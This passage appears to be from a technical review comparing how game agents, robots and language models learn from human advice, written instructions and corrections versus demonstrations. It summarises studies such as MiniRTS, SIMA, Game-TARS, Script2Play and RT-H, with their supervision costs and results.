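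In the improvement phase, the coach uses advice to guide the agent through a new task. The program records the successful moves and trains a second policy, π(a | s, τ), to make them without advice. This is behavioural cloning in which the demonstrator is the agent following advice. In the evaluation phase, the second policy performs the task alone.

Watkins and colleagues used three kinds of advice in the grid games of BabyAI. Action advice gave the next move. A waypoint gave a position, relative to the agent's own, to reach in 2 to 20 moves, and indicated whether to interact with an object on the way. A subgoal was a sentence such as "Open the red door". They also tested mazes in which the agent was either a point or a four-legged robot. The advice there was a direction or a waypoint, with no sentences.

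The researchers counted each piece of advice, each reward and each move of a demonstration as one unit of supervision. In the point maze, waypoints took one eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than one twentieth as many as a reward at every step. This count includes the grounding phase. After four new mazes, waypoints had saved at least as many units as grounding had used. With the four-legged robot, this would have taken more than the three mazes they tested, and possibly many more.

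The best advice in the point maze was therefore a pair of coordinates rather than a sentence. The agent needed fewer signals because each one covered several moves. It learned much faster when the coordinates gave a waypoint relative to its own position than when they gave the same waypoint on a fixed map, although it could have converted one into the other by subtraction.

In BabyAI, where the advice did include sentences, it showed no clear gain over demonstrations. About half of the agents that had learned to follow waypoints or subgoals performed poorly in the new levels, and Watkins and colleagues had to train them further with simpler advice. In one level, subgoals and waypoints were no more efficient than giving every move, because the agents misread the advice. Misunderstandings also limited the agents' final performance. In two of the robot's mazes, an agent trained on reward succeeded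 almost every time after a million units, while the agent trained with advice stopped improving earlier.

Most of the scripted advice contained no mistakes. When Watkins and colleagues replaced a large share of the waypoints with wrong ones nearby, performance fell sharply. They note that this test may exaggerate the problem, because a person would probably see that the agent was stuck and correct the advice.

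They also tried relabelling failed runs with the goals the agent had reached, as in ADEL, Nguyen and colleagues' method. This worked poorly in all but the simplest environments. They tested only a basic version, so the result is weak evidence against ADEL, but it fits the earlier finding that relabelling works only when the agent's attempts are sensible enough to describe.

### Thirty minutes with human coaches

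To check the scripted results, Watkins and colleagues asked fellow researchers to coach agents for 30 minutes. The agents had already learned to follow waypoints from a scripted coach, and the researchers gave new waypoints by clicking on the screen. In BabyAI, the agents had to fetch a key and open a locked door, a task they had never seen. Other participants demonstrated the same task with the arrow keys.

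Agents trained by coaching succeeded slightly less often on average than agents trained by demonstration, and their results varied more. Some coaches had trouble with the click-and-scroll controls, while the people giving demonstrations were already used to arrow keys. In the maze with the four-legged robot, people couldn't give demonstrations because the legs were too hard to control, but half an hour of coaching did about as well as reward training with 3,000 more units of supervision.

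Each condition had only two runs with the robot and three in BabyAI, so the results are suggestive at most. No one coached with sentences, so these trials compare clicks with key presses. They do show that people can give advice in tasks they can't demonstrate, a benefit that the scripted comparison could easily miss.

### Models that act as their own coach

Language models can skip much of the grounding phase because they can already read a comment. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use the same model as coach and learner. The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message from its code. The program then adds the feedback to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each part of the original answer. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards these new ones.

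For example, a model that should list the numbers up to n writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the characters "+ 1" from 0.8 to 0.1. Those characters get an advantage of

log(0.1 / 0.8) = −2.1

while parts whose probability stays the same get zero. GRPO, which compares the total scores of several answers, would give every part of the answer the same blame.

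On a set of programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8 per cent accuracy with this method and 41.2 per cent with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final result after the model had generated a quarter as many answers. The gains were larger for larger models, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to such models using information in the prompt better. As with the BabyAI agents, the method depends on how well the learner understands the advice.

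A model needs specific training to perform well without the advice. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on an attempt, a critique and a retry improved the retry but did little for the first attempt. They therefore trained the model to produce the improved answer from the original question alone, and scored each retry against the average first attempt. For example, if one of four first attempts succeeds and all four retries succeed, each retry gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the retries only with one another would give each an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the critique.

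Later results are less clear. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports that this kind of self-teaching alone brought only modest improvements, and proposes also training the model to predict the feedback. Song and colleagues had already trained models to predict critiques as a second training method.

The feedback in this research usually comes from a program. In *MulFeRL* (2026), for instance, GPT-4o writes it. Song and colleagues describe written feedback as taking less effort than a full demonstration, much as Nguyen and colleagues did five years earlier, but a comparison in which a language model gives the feedback can't measure how much effort it would take a person.

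### Networks that start without a shared language

In the games where people taught people, chat worked well partly because both players already knew words such as "pink" and "circle". *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* removes this advantage by using neural networks that have to develop their own signals.

The teacher network receives the values of several colours and shapes. The student sees three objects and picks one, and both earn its value. In the language condition, the teacher sends up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 that start with no meaning. In the demonstration condition, the teacher picks two sets of three objects and marks the best object in each. The two networks train together for 128,000 games, so the teacher learns which signals help and the student learns what they mean.

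With three colours and three shapes, there are only 36 ways to assign the values. Both methods did about equally well on the assignments used in training, but demonstrations did better on new ones. The networks that used symbols had overfitted, learning signals for particular assignments that didn't carry over to others.

The ranking reversed with four colours and four shapes, which allow 576 assignments. Symbols worked about as well with five of each and slightly less well with six, while demonstrations became steadily less effective. This is probably because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good".

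Reducing the teacher's training also hurt teaching by demonstration more than teaching with symbols. When the teacher had seen only 5 per cent of the possible assignments, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught with symbols still did well above it. That teacher used only two different messages, so each had to stand for a broad group of assignments. In a separate analysis of individual messages, one tended to occur in games where red, blue, squares and circles were valuable.

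Ten symbols allow far more combinations than two demonstrations do, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Even with six colours and six shapes, there are enough pairs of demonstrations for each assignment to have a different pair. The researchers also found the same pattern with other message lengths and numbers of demonstrations.

These results suggest that a learner doesn't need to know human words in advance to benefit from a general rule. But the networks developed their shared vocabulary over 128,000 games of joint training, during which the teacher adjusted to the student after every batch. A person can't change their language to suit a network in this way. Each demonstration was also a single choice among three objects, so the student never had to copy a long series of moves.

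More recent experiments with scripted teachers tend to use English. In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that compares each of the agent's moves with an expert's. The program comments on the last move, for example "You seem to be heading away from the right route", and suggests the next one. Across four simulated environments, these comments raised average performance from 38 to 48 per cent. When GPT-4 reworded the comments in many ways, performance rose to 58 per cent.

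The first gain may have little to do with language, because the suggestions included the expert's next action, which the agents without comments never received. The second gain is better evidence that language itself matters, because the rewording added variety but no information about the task. Researchers who use a scripted teacher with one fixed sentence for each situation may therefore underestimate what an agent can learn from the varied way people talk.

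### Counting signals and counting seconds

Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that treating every unit of supervision as equally costly is a strong simplification. A small example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose an agent needs 100 guided games to learn the key-and-door task, whichever way a person guides it. A demonstration takes 20 key presses per game. A coach who uses language needs three sentences: "pick up the key", "open the door" and "go to the green square". If a key press takes one second and a sentence takes ten, the totals are:

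| | Signals per game | Signals in 100 games | Time per signal | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 2,000 | 1 second | 33 minutes |
| Sentences | 3 | 300 | 10 seconds | 50 minutes |

Demonstration requires almost seven times as many signals as language but takes a third less time. At these speeds, a sentence saves time only if it replaces more than ten key presses, so the same three sentences would be faster than demonstration in a game of 40 moves. Three clicks per game, at two seconds each, would take ten minutes in total, less than either method.

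The eightfold saving in the point maze is just as sensitive to how long advice takes to give. One waypoint replaced about eight moves of demonstration, so the full saving remains if a waypoint takes as long to give as a move. At one second per move, a coach who had to express each waypoint as a ten-second sentence would take longer to advise than to demonstrate, ten seconds against about eight.

Nguyen and colleagues counted differently. They treated a whole demonstration as one response, just like a whole description, although the average request has 26 words and the average route has six moves. The size of DAgger's lead in navigation depends on the unit:

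| What counts as one unit | DAgger | ADEL | ADEL relative to DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45,000 | 406,000 | 9 times |
| One move or one description | 270,000 | 406,000 | 1.5 times |
| One hour, at 1 second per move and 10 per description | 75 | 1,128 | 15 times |

Saying 26 words aloud takes roughly ten seconds, and typing them would take longer. For ADEL to take less of the teacher's time, each DAgger demonstration would have to take more than 90 seconds, which is unlikely if the teacher can choose the next location with a click. In word editing, the threshold is about 49 seconds, and someone who has never seen a regular expression would need far longer than that to write one. A programmer might need much less, so which method takes less of the teacher's time depends on who is teaching.

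Even time per signal can be misleading, because a coach who gives three waypoints in a minute still has to watch for the whole minute. Watkins and colleagues tested a version in which the coach comments on recorded games afterwards and can skip the parts that need no help. This version worked at least as well as live advice in the mazes, but worse in BabyAI.

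## Game agents trained on recorded human play

Recordings of human play let researchers test teaching through language that comes from people instead of scripts. If the recordings include sentences about what the player was doing, researchers can train one agent on the actions alone and another on the same actions plus the sentences. Both agents copy the same moves, so a difference in their performance shows what the sentences add. This comparison doesn't measure how much an agent would learn from sentences alone, or whether the people who wrote them could have helped more by recording extra games.

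### One player gives orders and the other carries them out

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) used this design in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. Each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. For example, only archers and guard towers can attack a dragon.

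Two people teamed up against a program. One, the instructor, planned the strategy and typed orders but couldn't control any units. The other, the executor, controlled the units and had to follow the orders rather than try to win. Over 5,392 games, instructors typed 76,045 orders, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". Games lasted an average of 16 minutes and contained an average of 14 orders, each of which led to about seven actions.

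The researchers then trained a program for each role by behavioural cloning. The instructor program looks at the game and either picks one of the 500 orders that people used most often or leaves the last one in force. The executor program reads the five most recent orders and chooses an action for every unit. Together, they take action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = Σ I(m | s) E(a | s, m)

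where I is the instructor, E is the executor, and the sum runs over the possible orders m. The agent gives itself orders while it plays, so it has no human help in the test.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an executor on the same actions without any orders. When the two agents played each other, the one that used language won 57.9 per cent of games, lost 30.5 per cent and drew the rest. It won 52.9 per cent when its executor read only the latest order, because some orders, such as one to keep scouting, still apply after the next one arrives.

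The recordings probably favour the agent trained with language. The people controlling the units were following orders, so an agent trained without those orders had to copy moves without the reasons for them. If the same people had planned their own games, their moves might have been easier to learn from directly.

The experiment also gives both agents the same recorded actions, but the orders took a second person's time. The games took about 1,440 hours, at 16 minutes each, and two people were needed throughout. Playing separately, they could have recorded about twice as many games. Nobody trained an agent on twice as many games, so the result shows that the orders were useful but not that they were the best use of the second person's time.

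### Labels, words and word order

An order might help only because it marks a stage of the game, such as gathering, building or attacking. To test this, Hu and colleagues changed how the executor represents orders. In the one-hot version, each common order has its own code, so the codes for "build 2 dragons" and "build 3 dragons" are no more alike than those for any other two orders. All rare orders share one code for "unknown".

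The bag-of-words version represents an order as the sum of its words. It can use what it learned about "dragons" in one order to understand another, but it can't tell "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". The full version reads the words in sequence. The table gives each version's results against the agent that learned without orders, whose own row shows it playing a copy of itself:

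| How the executor reads orders | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One code per order | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Sum of the words | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in sequence | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Half of the rise from 41.2 to 57.9 per cent came from the codes, which carry no information about words. Sharing words between orders added 4.6 points and word order another 3.7. The evidence for word order is the weakest because reading the words in sequence hardly improved the executor's predictions of the human players' moves.

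Processing the words in each order helped more when the instructor program had more orders to choose from. With a list of 50 orders, an instructor that treated each order as a separate item won 44.6 per cent of games, and one that read the words in sequence won 47.8 per cent. With 500 orders, the win rates were 43.1 and 57.9 per cent. Most of the added orders are uncommon, so the first instructor has few examples of each, while the second can learn about an order from others that use the same words.

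As in the experiments where people taught people, the benefit may not depend on English. A menu with separate boxes for the action, the unit, the number and the target would also give the agent parts to recombine, though players would first have to learn to use it.

The agent's orders and actions didn't always match. The executor sometimes acted without an order, partly because some of the recorded players had done so, and the instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have.

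### When orders lose their meaning

Copying people also limits how well an agent can play. Training the instructor and executor programs together on a reward for winning could raise that limit, but the reward doesn't depend on what the words mean. The two programs may therefore come to use "attack" to mean "retreat", a problem known as semantic drift.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when this happens in a very small game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button, and both earn a reward if it pushes red for the triangle or blue for the square. Suppose the executor initially follows the message 70 per cent of the time, but the instructor sends the right message only 20 per cent of the time. The pair can improve if the instructor learns to send the right messages,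 or if the executor learns to do the opposite of what it is told.

In this model, the executor learns to reverse the meanings of the words whenever the two starting rates add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.9, so the trained pair always earns the reward, but the executor pushes blue when the instructor says "push red". If a person later replaced the instructor, the executor would do the opposite of every order.

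The remedy is to have the same executor also work for a second instructor, whose task pairs the triangle with blue and the square with red. If both instructors start with the same habits, a message that is wrong in one task is right in the other, so the two tasks' effects on the executor cancel out at first. Meanwhile, each instructor learns to use the words as the executor already understands them. Jacob and colleagues proved that the words then keep their meanings, provided the executor starts out right more than half the time. In MiniRTS, sharing one executor across several versions of the game also reduced drift.

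### New recipes from familiar steps

In MiniRTS, the agents trained and played in the same game. *Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020) tested whether sentences also help an agent with tasks it has never seen. Its game takes place on a five-by-five grid, where the player collects tools, mines materials and makes objects at a crafting table. Making a diamond pickaxe, for example, involves mining or crafting five items in turn, and a locked door may block the way.

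Online workers typed an instruction, carried it out and then typed the next. Their 5,601 games contain 166,714 moves and 35,901 instructions, roughly one instruction for every five moves. The recordings cover 14 crafting tasks. The researchers kept another 35 tasks, which combine similar steps in new ways, for testing.

The agent has two parts, as in MiniRTS. One writes the next step in words, such as "go to key and press grab", and the other chooses moves based on the game and that sentence. After learning from the recordings, the agent practised with a reward for finishing an object within 100 moves. Chen and colleagues froze the part that writes sentences during this practice, because training it on reward distorted its language. In the test, the agent was given only the object to make and had to write the steps itself.

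An agent with an extra part might do better even if the sentences were useless. So besides training agents on the same moves without language, the researchers trained one agent whose extra part reconstructed the current situation and another whose extra part predicted the next one.

On the 14 familiar tasks, the agent with language did at least as well as the others. On the 35 new ones, it did better on average, without any new demonstrations or reward. The instructions it wrote for new objects reflected the actual recipes. This suggests that sentences helped it recognise a step it had learned in one recipe and use it in another. The test used only a small world, though, and the workers' instructions had a vocabulary of just 212 words.

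### What an agent without language can't be asked to do

Few projects have tried removing language from a large game agent. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) compares the first SIMA agent, the predecessor of SIMA 2, with a version that received no instructions in training or testing. That version did very poorly in all seven environments where the researchers measured success.

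The SIMA comparison tests something different from the MiniRTS comparison. Both MiniRTS agents had the same goal, to win the game. Each SIMA task was to follow an instruction, such as lifting a green cube, and an agent that doesn't receive the instruction can't know which object to lift. That agent's failure shows that the full agent used the instructions and that the tasks required them, but not that learning from sentences made the full agent better at controlling the game.

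Even this narrower result depends on how researchers design the tasks. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess that it should cut the carrot. The SIMA researchers aimed for scenes that allowed several tasks, and in many of their own test environments they failed the agent if it touched the wrong object first.

### How the large agents divide the work

The large agents of 2025 and 2026 learn to control a game mainly from recorded actions, and learn from sentences which of their skills to use. The pairs of players who recorded games for SIMA 2 had much the same roles as the instructor and executor in MiniRTS. SIMA 2 takes the executor's role, and a person usually gives the instructions. In some tests, a larger Gemini model instead processed the recent video at intervals and generated the next instruction.

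The recordings of human play contain no reasoning or conversation, so the team had a Gemini model add both to a relatively small number of good examples. For the later reinforcement learning, people explored saved games and suggested tasks that a player could complete starting from them. The team then removed tasks that a person couldn't finish in time.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it had trained on. Neither agent had trained on Minecraft, where the predecessor completed two of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. But SIMA 2 also used a different base model, trained on an additional game and learned from rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to its instructions.

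*Lumine* (2025), from the company ByteDance, describes an agent that uses far fewer sentences. It plays Genshin Impact, a game set in a large open world, and learned in three stages:

| Stage | Recorded play | What accompanies the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 1,731 hours | Almost no instructions |
| Following instructions | 200 hours | Short instructions |
| Longer missions | 15 hours | Written thoughts about what to do next |

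To produce the instructions, people sorted 165 hours of play into 38 kinds of activity, and a small model learned to label the rest. The researchers then took four-second clips around the points where a player switched activity and had GPT-4.1 write instructions for the clips. They chose these points because the first-stage agent already interacted well with whatever was nearby but had trouble stopping to go somewhere else.

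After the second stage, the agent's success rate on simple tasks was 61 per cent higher than before, and it was above 80 per cent in all four categories. The gain was smallest for collecting objects (23 per cent) and largest in combat, where the rate doubled. Training on the instructions without the first stage gave worse results overall, especially on hard tasks. The exception was talking to other characters, which the agent did slightly better without the first stage, probably because the recorded players often walked past characters without speaking to them.

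More detailed instructions helped without any further training. The agent succeeded in two of five attempts when told to collect iron ore, and in all five when told to hit the rock and pick up what fell. The longer instruction included a plan, and in the third stage the agent learned to write such plans itself. On five parts of a long story mission, it succeeded in 10 of 15 runs before this stage and 14 of 15 afterwards. It completed the whole mission in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 for new players and 53 for experts.

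Each stage trained the agent on actions as well as words, so neither improvement measures the effect of language alone. The third stage also used recordings of the mission in the test. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers would have to train a second agent for just as long on the same 200 hours with the sentences removed, then give both agents a goal that doesn't need a sentence, such as finishing a mission that the game marks on the screen. Few large projects have published a comparison like this. The large projects show that adding language to recorded actions is useful, but none of them replaces the actions with language.

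### Behavioural inertia

A player who is walking forward usually keeps walking forward. In the recordings used to train *Game-TARS* (2025), another ByteDance agent, more than 90 per cent of actions were the same as the one before. An agent can predict most of them by repeating its last action without using the screen or the instruction, a habit known as behavioural inertia. An agent with a similar fault may press familiar keys even when they are wrong, such as the space bar to jump when its prompt sets the up arrow as the jump key.

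Game-TARS learned from about 20,000 hours of play, followed by about 2,000 hours of more selective training that covered some 500 games. One way it kept the agent from relying on familiar keys was to change the keys in the recordings at random. For example, it might replace every W in a recording with an X and add to the prompt that X moves the player forward, so the agent has to read the prompt to know which key to press.

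The developers also gave repeated actions less weight in training. If the action has stayed the same for k steps, including the current one, its weight is

w = (1/2)^(k − 1)

so a new action counts fully, its first repetition counts half and the next a quarter. Suppose a player holds W for 20 steps and then presses F to open a chest. With equal weights, the decision to press F makes up one twenty-first of the total. With the new weights, the 20 steps of walking add up to about 2, so pressing F makes up a third.

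The agent trained with these weights predicted 47 per cent of recorded actions correctly, compared with 59 per cent without them, but its accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12 to 39 per cent. Its success rate in Minecraft also rose, from 14.5 to 22.2 per cent in combat and from 37.8 to 42.3 per cent in tasks that use menus, but only from 44.9 to 46.2 per cent in exploring and handling objects.

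This may explain why the developers of the first SIMA agent found that accuracy in predicting recorded actions was at best weakly related to success in play. They countered inertia with another method, called classifier-free guidance. The agent calculates its next action once with the instruction and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. If the instruction makes turning left only slightly more likely, the exaggeration can be enough to overcome the habit of walking forward. This substantially improved how well the agent followed instructions in the three environments where they tested it.

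*Game-TARS* also tested the effect of language that the agent writes for itself. Its players had said their thoughts aloud while playing, and the agent learned to produce similar thoughts:

| When the agent writes thoughts | Minecraft success | Score in Doom, a shooting game | Score in 2048, a number puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 |
| When needed | 63% | 11.5 | 924 |

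Thinking in words more than doubled the score in the puzzle, where planning matters most, but it lowered the score in the shooting game. Generating thoughts took time, and the agent sometimes stopped early because it wrongly concluded that it had reached its goal.

### Labels for every stage of a task

Inertia can also affect whole stages of a task. An agent told to approach a building, scout the entrance, fight the enemy and fall back to cover may fight well but keep chasing the enemy when it should retreat. A single instruction for the whole recording doesn't show when the player moved from one stage to the next.

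*AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,028 hours of play from 42 games. Each of the 5.48 million episodes has an overall instruction, subgoals with the start and end of each, and descriptions of the skills used.

A vision-language model wrote the labels from the video and the recorded controls. It started a new subgoal when the player's aim or target changed, whereas an earlier dataset set its levels by how long each stretch lasted. Two other models checked every episode, and the researchers kept only the episodes that both accepted. People inspected 500 of the recordings and approved the labels in 95.8 per cent of their assessments.

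Labels written after play can match what happens on screen but get the player's reason wrong. For example, a player who runs behind a wall may be retreating or just taking a short cut. The live instructions recorded for SIMA 2 avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues present a dataset rather than a trained agent, so the benefit of the extra levels has yet to be tested.

### Scripted play against human play

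A program can choose an instruction first and then play to carry it out, which avoids having to guess what a recorded player wanted. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write small games in Roblox, a platform for user-made games, along with programs that play them. These programs have access to the exact position of every object, but they act through the keyboard and mouse as a person would. Another program checks each attempt, and only successful ones become training data. Together with scripted Minecraft play, the data came to 150.3 hours.

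The games come in pairs with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so the agent can't work out what to do from the scene alone. A game fails the checks if an attempt at the wrong target counts as success, or if an agent can often succeed by waiting, holding down the forward key or pressing keys at random. Training gave five times the usual weight to moments when the teacher changed which keys it was holding.

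They tested the resulting agent, Script2Play, on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks with written instructions. The table compares it with Game-TARS and with an agent built by OpenHA's own developers. Qwen models are openly available models that process text and images, and some of the hours are estimates by Liu and colleagues:

| Agent | Base model | All recorded play | Minecraft play | Average success |
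|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHA agent | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 145 hours | 145 hours | 31.5% |
| Game-TARS | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20,000 hours | 560 hours | 42.5% |
| Game-TARS | ByteDance's own model | 22,000 hours | 560 hours | 64.5% |
| Script2Play | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 26.9 hours | 26.9 hours | 45.9% |
| Script2Play | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 150.3 hours | 26.9 hours | 69.6% |

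The best version of Script2Play beat the best version of Game-TARS with less than one hundredth of the recorded play. Part of that lead may come from Script2Play's newer base model. When both used the same base model, Script2Play led by only 3.4 points, though it still used far less data. Hours of recorded play are also a poor predictor of performance. VPT, an agent that learned from about 70,000 hours of Minecraft, averaged 3.5 per cent on the same test.

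Liu and colleagues also compared human and scripted play more closely. They trained one copy of a model on about 8.7 hours of human play and another on about 8.7 hours of scripted play, with matching amounts of data for every task and instructions drawn from the same descriptions. On 136 new tasks, the agent trained on scripted play led by 9.7 to 18.3 points, depending on how long the two had trained. On tasks like those in training, from its second pass through the data onwards, it also beat an agent trained on 40.4 hours of human play. The agent with more human data did better only on tasks that use menus.

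Both agents had the same kind of instructions, so the difference in results comes from the actions they were trained on. The scripted teachers never wandered, and every attempt completed exactly the instructed task. A script may also be easier to copy than many people who each play differently. The advantage is limited to tasks for which someone can write a reliable script, which usually requires access to the game's internal state.

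General-purpose models now do well on the same Minecraft test. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 82.7 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 74.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 68.9. These models may have been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, which makes it even harder to tell how much an agent learns from the sentences in its gameplay data. Script2Play scored 0.64 out of 1 in five games built with an engine it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.47 for the best general-purpose model in that test, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

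## Corrections to robots and language-model agents

People who work with a robot arm or a writing assistant see its mistakes as they happen. They can correct the agent by replacing what it did, for instance by taking over the controls, or by telling it in words what to do differently. In *RT-H* (2024), Belkhale, Ding and colleagues trained robots on both kinds of correction and compared the results.

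### Correcting a phrase or a movement

The RT-H policy makes each decision in two steps. It receives a camera image and a task, such as "close the pistachio jar", and first predicts a short phrase for the next movement, such as "rotate arm right". It then predicts the exact movement of the arm from the image, the task and the phrase. If l is the task and z the phrase, the policy is

π(a, z | s, l) = π_h(z | s, l) π_l(a | s, l, z)

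The two parts resemble the instructor and executor in MiniRTS, but a phrase here covers a short stretch of arm movement rather than a stage of a battle.

A program wrote the phrases for the training data by measuring how the robot moved in 100,000 demonstrations, ignoring small movements and naming the larger ones. This produced more than 2,500 phrases. The same phrase can lead to different movements. For example, the robot responded to "move arm forward" by tilting its gripper when it was reaching for a napkin, and by angling it downwards to avoid hitting a cereal dispenser.

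The researchers also trained RT-2, an earlier policy that predicts movements directly, on the same demonstrations. In ten attempts at each of eight difficult tasks, RT-H succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts and RT-2 in 25 per cent. RT-H did much worse when the researchers replaced the phrases with arbitrary numbers. As in MiniRTS, using the same words in different commands helped.

The researchers then collected 30 corrected episodes per task for each policy, leaving out any that ended in failure. People corrected RT-H by entering a new phrase, which they could type, speak or choose with a shortcut key. They corrected RT-2 by steering the arm with a virtual-reality controller. Each policy trained on the corrections to its own mistakes:

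| Policy | What it learned from the corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H | Phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Phrases and the movements that followed | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2 | Movements made by remote control | 25% | 13% |

A phrase is easier to learn from because the robot already knows how to carry it out. Training only has to change which phrase it picks, and the right one may already be among its likelier choices. When researchers gave RT-H the correct phrase, the error in its predicted movements fell by about a quarter, so a large part of that error came from choosing the wrong phrase.

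When a person corrects the robot by remote control, the new movements may differ greatly from the original demonstrations. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this difference, the small amount of data and the single round of correction all contributed to RT-2 getting worse. Movements can be a poor training target even when they come from the robot's own policy, as the middle row of the table shows. The robot had sometimes hardly moved while following a correction, for example after gripping the jar lid, and after training on those movements it tended to stay almost still at those points.

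The two policies started with different success rates and made different mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the corrections themselves. Training RT-H on remote-control corrections would have shown this, but nobody tried it. RT-2's decline was also only about ten fewer successes, with 80 attempts per policy.

The result doesn't depend on people using language either, since they can press a shortcut key for "move arm left" instead of saying it. The advantage comes from using a signal for a behaviour the robot has already learned, and it disappears if the robot can't carry out that behaviour well. An operator who says "left" and watches the arm overshoot the bowl may find it quicker to take over.

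### Adding a reason to a takeover

Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested related questions without repeating this comparison. The closest is *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026). A person takes over when the robot is about to fail, fixes the problem and gives a reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the recording and the reason into a rule with a condition and a cost. In the mug example, the condition might be that the robot is placing the mug, and the cost might be how far the mug tilts.

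A program then checks the rule against the recording. Suppose the mug tilted by 10, 20 and 30 degrees in the last moments before the takeover and by 5 degrees during it. The average tilt fell from 20 degrees to 5, so the rule fits what the person did. The smallest tilt before the takeover, 10 degrees, becomes the threshold. The robot's policy doesn't change, but whenever the tilt exceeds the threshold in a later attempt, the policy proposes several movements, the program predicts the tilt after each, and the robot makes the one with the smallest predicted tilt.

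The researchers also retrained a copy of the policy on the takeover movements alone. In simulation, this helped when the robot started from the positions where people had corrected it, but not when the objects or the scene changed. The rules still worked after either change. On a task with a coffee mug, the success rate after eight corrections was 84 per cent with the rules, compared with 28 per cent with retraining. Bahety and colleagues say in one place that retraining used the same number of corrections and in another that it used three times as many. A rule about not hitting a coffee machine's steam handle, learned from a single correction, prevented the collision in all ten new scenes tested.

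This matches the games with coloured objects, where a general rule was more useful than examples once the layout changed. But the method that used sentences also learned in a different way, and the study has no version that infers rules from takeovers alone, so the 84 per cent can't be credited to the sentences.

Abi Nader and colleagues explain more clearly what a sentence can add. Steering a car away from traffic cones may also change its lane position and its distance from a puddle. A program that learns only from the steering adjusts the value it places on each feature in proportion to how much the turn changed that feature, so it may infer that the driver cares about all three. Adding "Stay far from the cones!" limits the adjustment mainly to the cones, while with the vaguer "Stay away!" the program relies more on the steering. In their simulations, using both signals reduced the error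 in the learned values by more than 70 per cent compared with steering alone.

Software can turn a person's physical correction into words. The method in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) adds up the movements in the correction and uses a fixed rule to write a matching command. The robot then trains on both the movements and the command. Researchers can therefore change what the robot learns from without changing what the person does.

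### Which mistakes a sentence can fix

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two robot policies on simulated household tasks. In about half of the instructions that led to failures, the robot misunderstood the task, for instance which bowl was "the middle bowl". In nearly a quarter, it picked the wrong object. In slightly fewer, it reached the right object but moved too far or not far enough, or used the wrong force. In the rest, it completed one step and abandoned the next.

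One method is meant to correct a robot's errors of distance and force without retraining it. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and a program adds that correction to the robot's own movements in later attempts.

After researchers moved a real robot's base, the robot picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 attempts. With one correction for each failing set of ten attempts, it succeeded in all 30. A second test with a familiar object had the same result, and with a new object successes rose from 2 to 24. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Successes at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the robot never got past the first step.

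Those failures show the limits of turning a sentence into a push, since a push can't specify "the other bowl". In one simulated task, a fixed push also spoiled 8 of 41 attempts that would have succeeded, while rescuing 5 of 9 that would have failed. The robot learns nothing it could use in another task. The researchers also wrote all the corrections themselves, so the times may not apply to other people.

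*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that reuses people's corrections in later tasks. A language model writes a program to control the robot, a person comments on what went wrong, and the model saves the comment as a rule or a piece of code. Six people taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then to stand a box upright on a shelf. With the rules from the first task, the second needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial, compared with 4.67 without those rules.

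The person's judgement also mattered. Across eight tasks, programs written with human corrections succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38 per cent for programs written with corrections from a vision-language model. Kwon and colleagues found a larger gap when they asked GPT-5 mini to write corrections from the same videos: none of its corrections turned a failed attempt into a success. GPT-5 mini is much weaker than the models of late 2026, but Kwon and colleagues suggest that judging the size and timing of a movement remains difficult for newer models.

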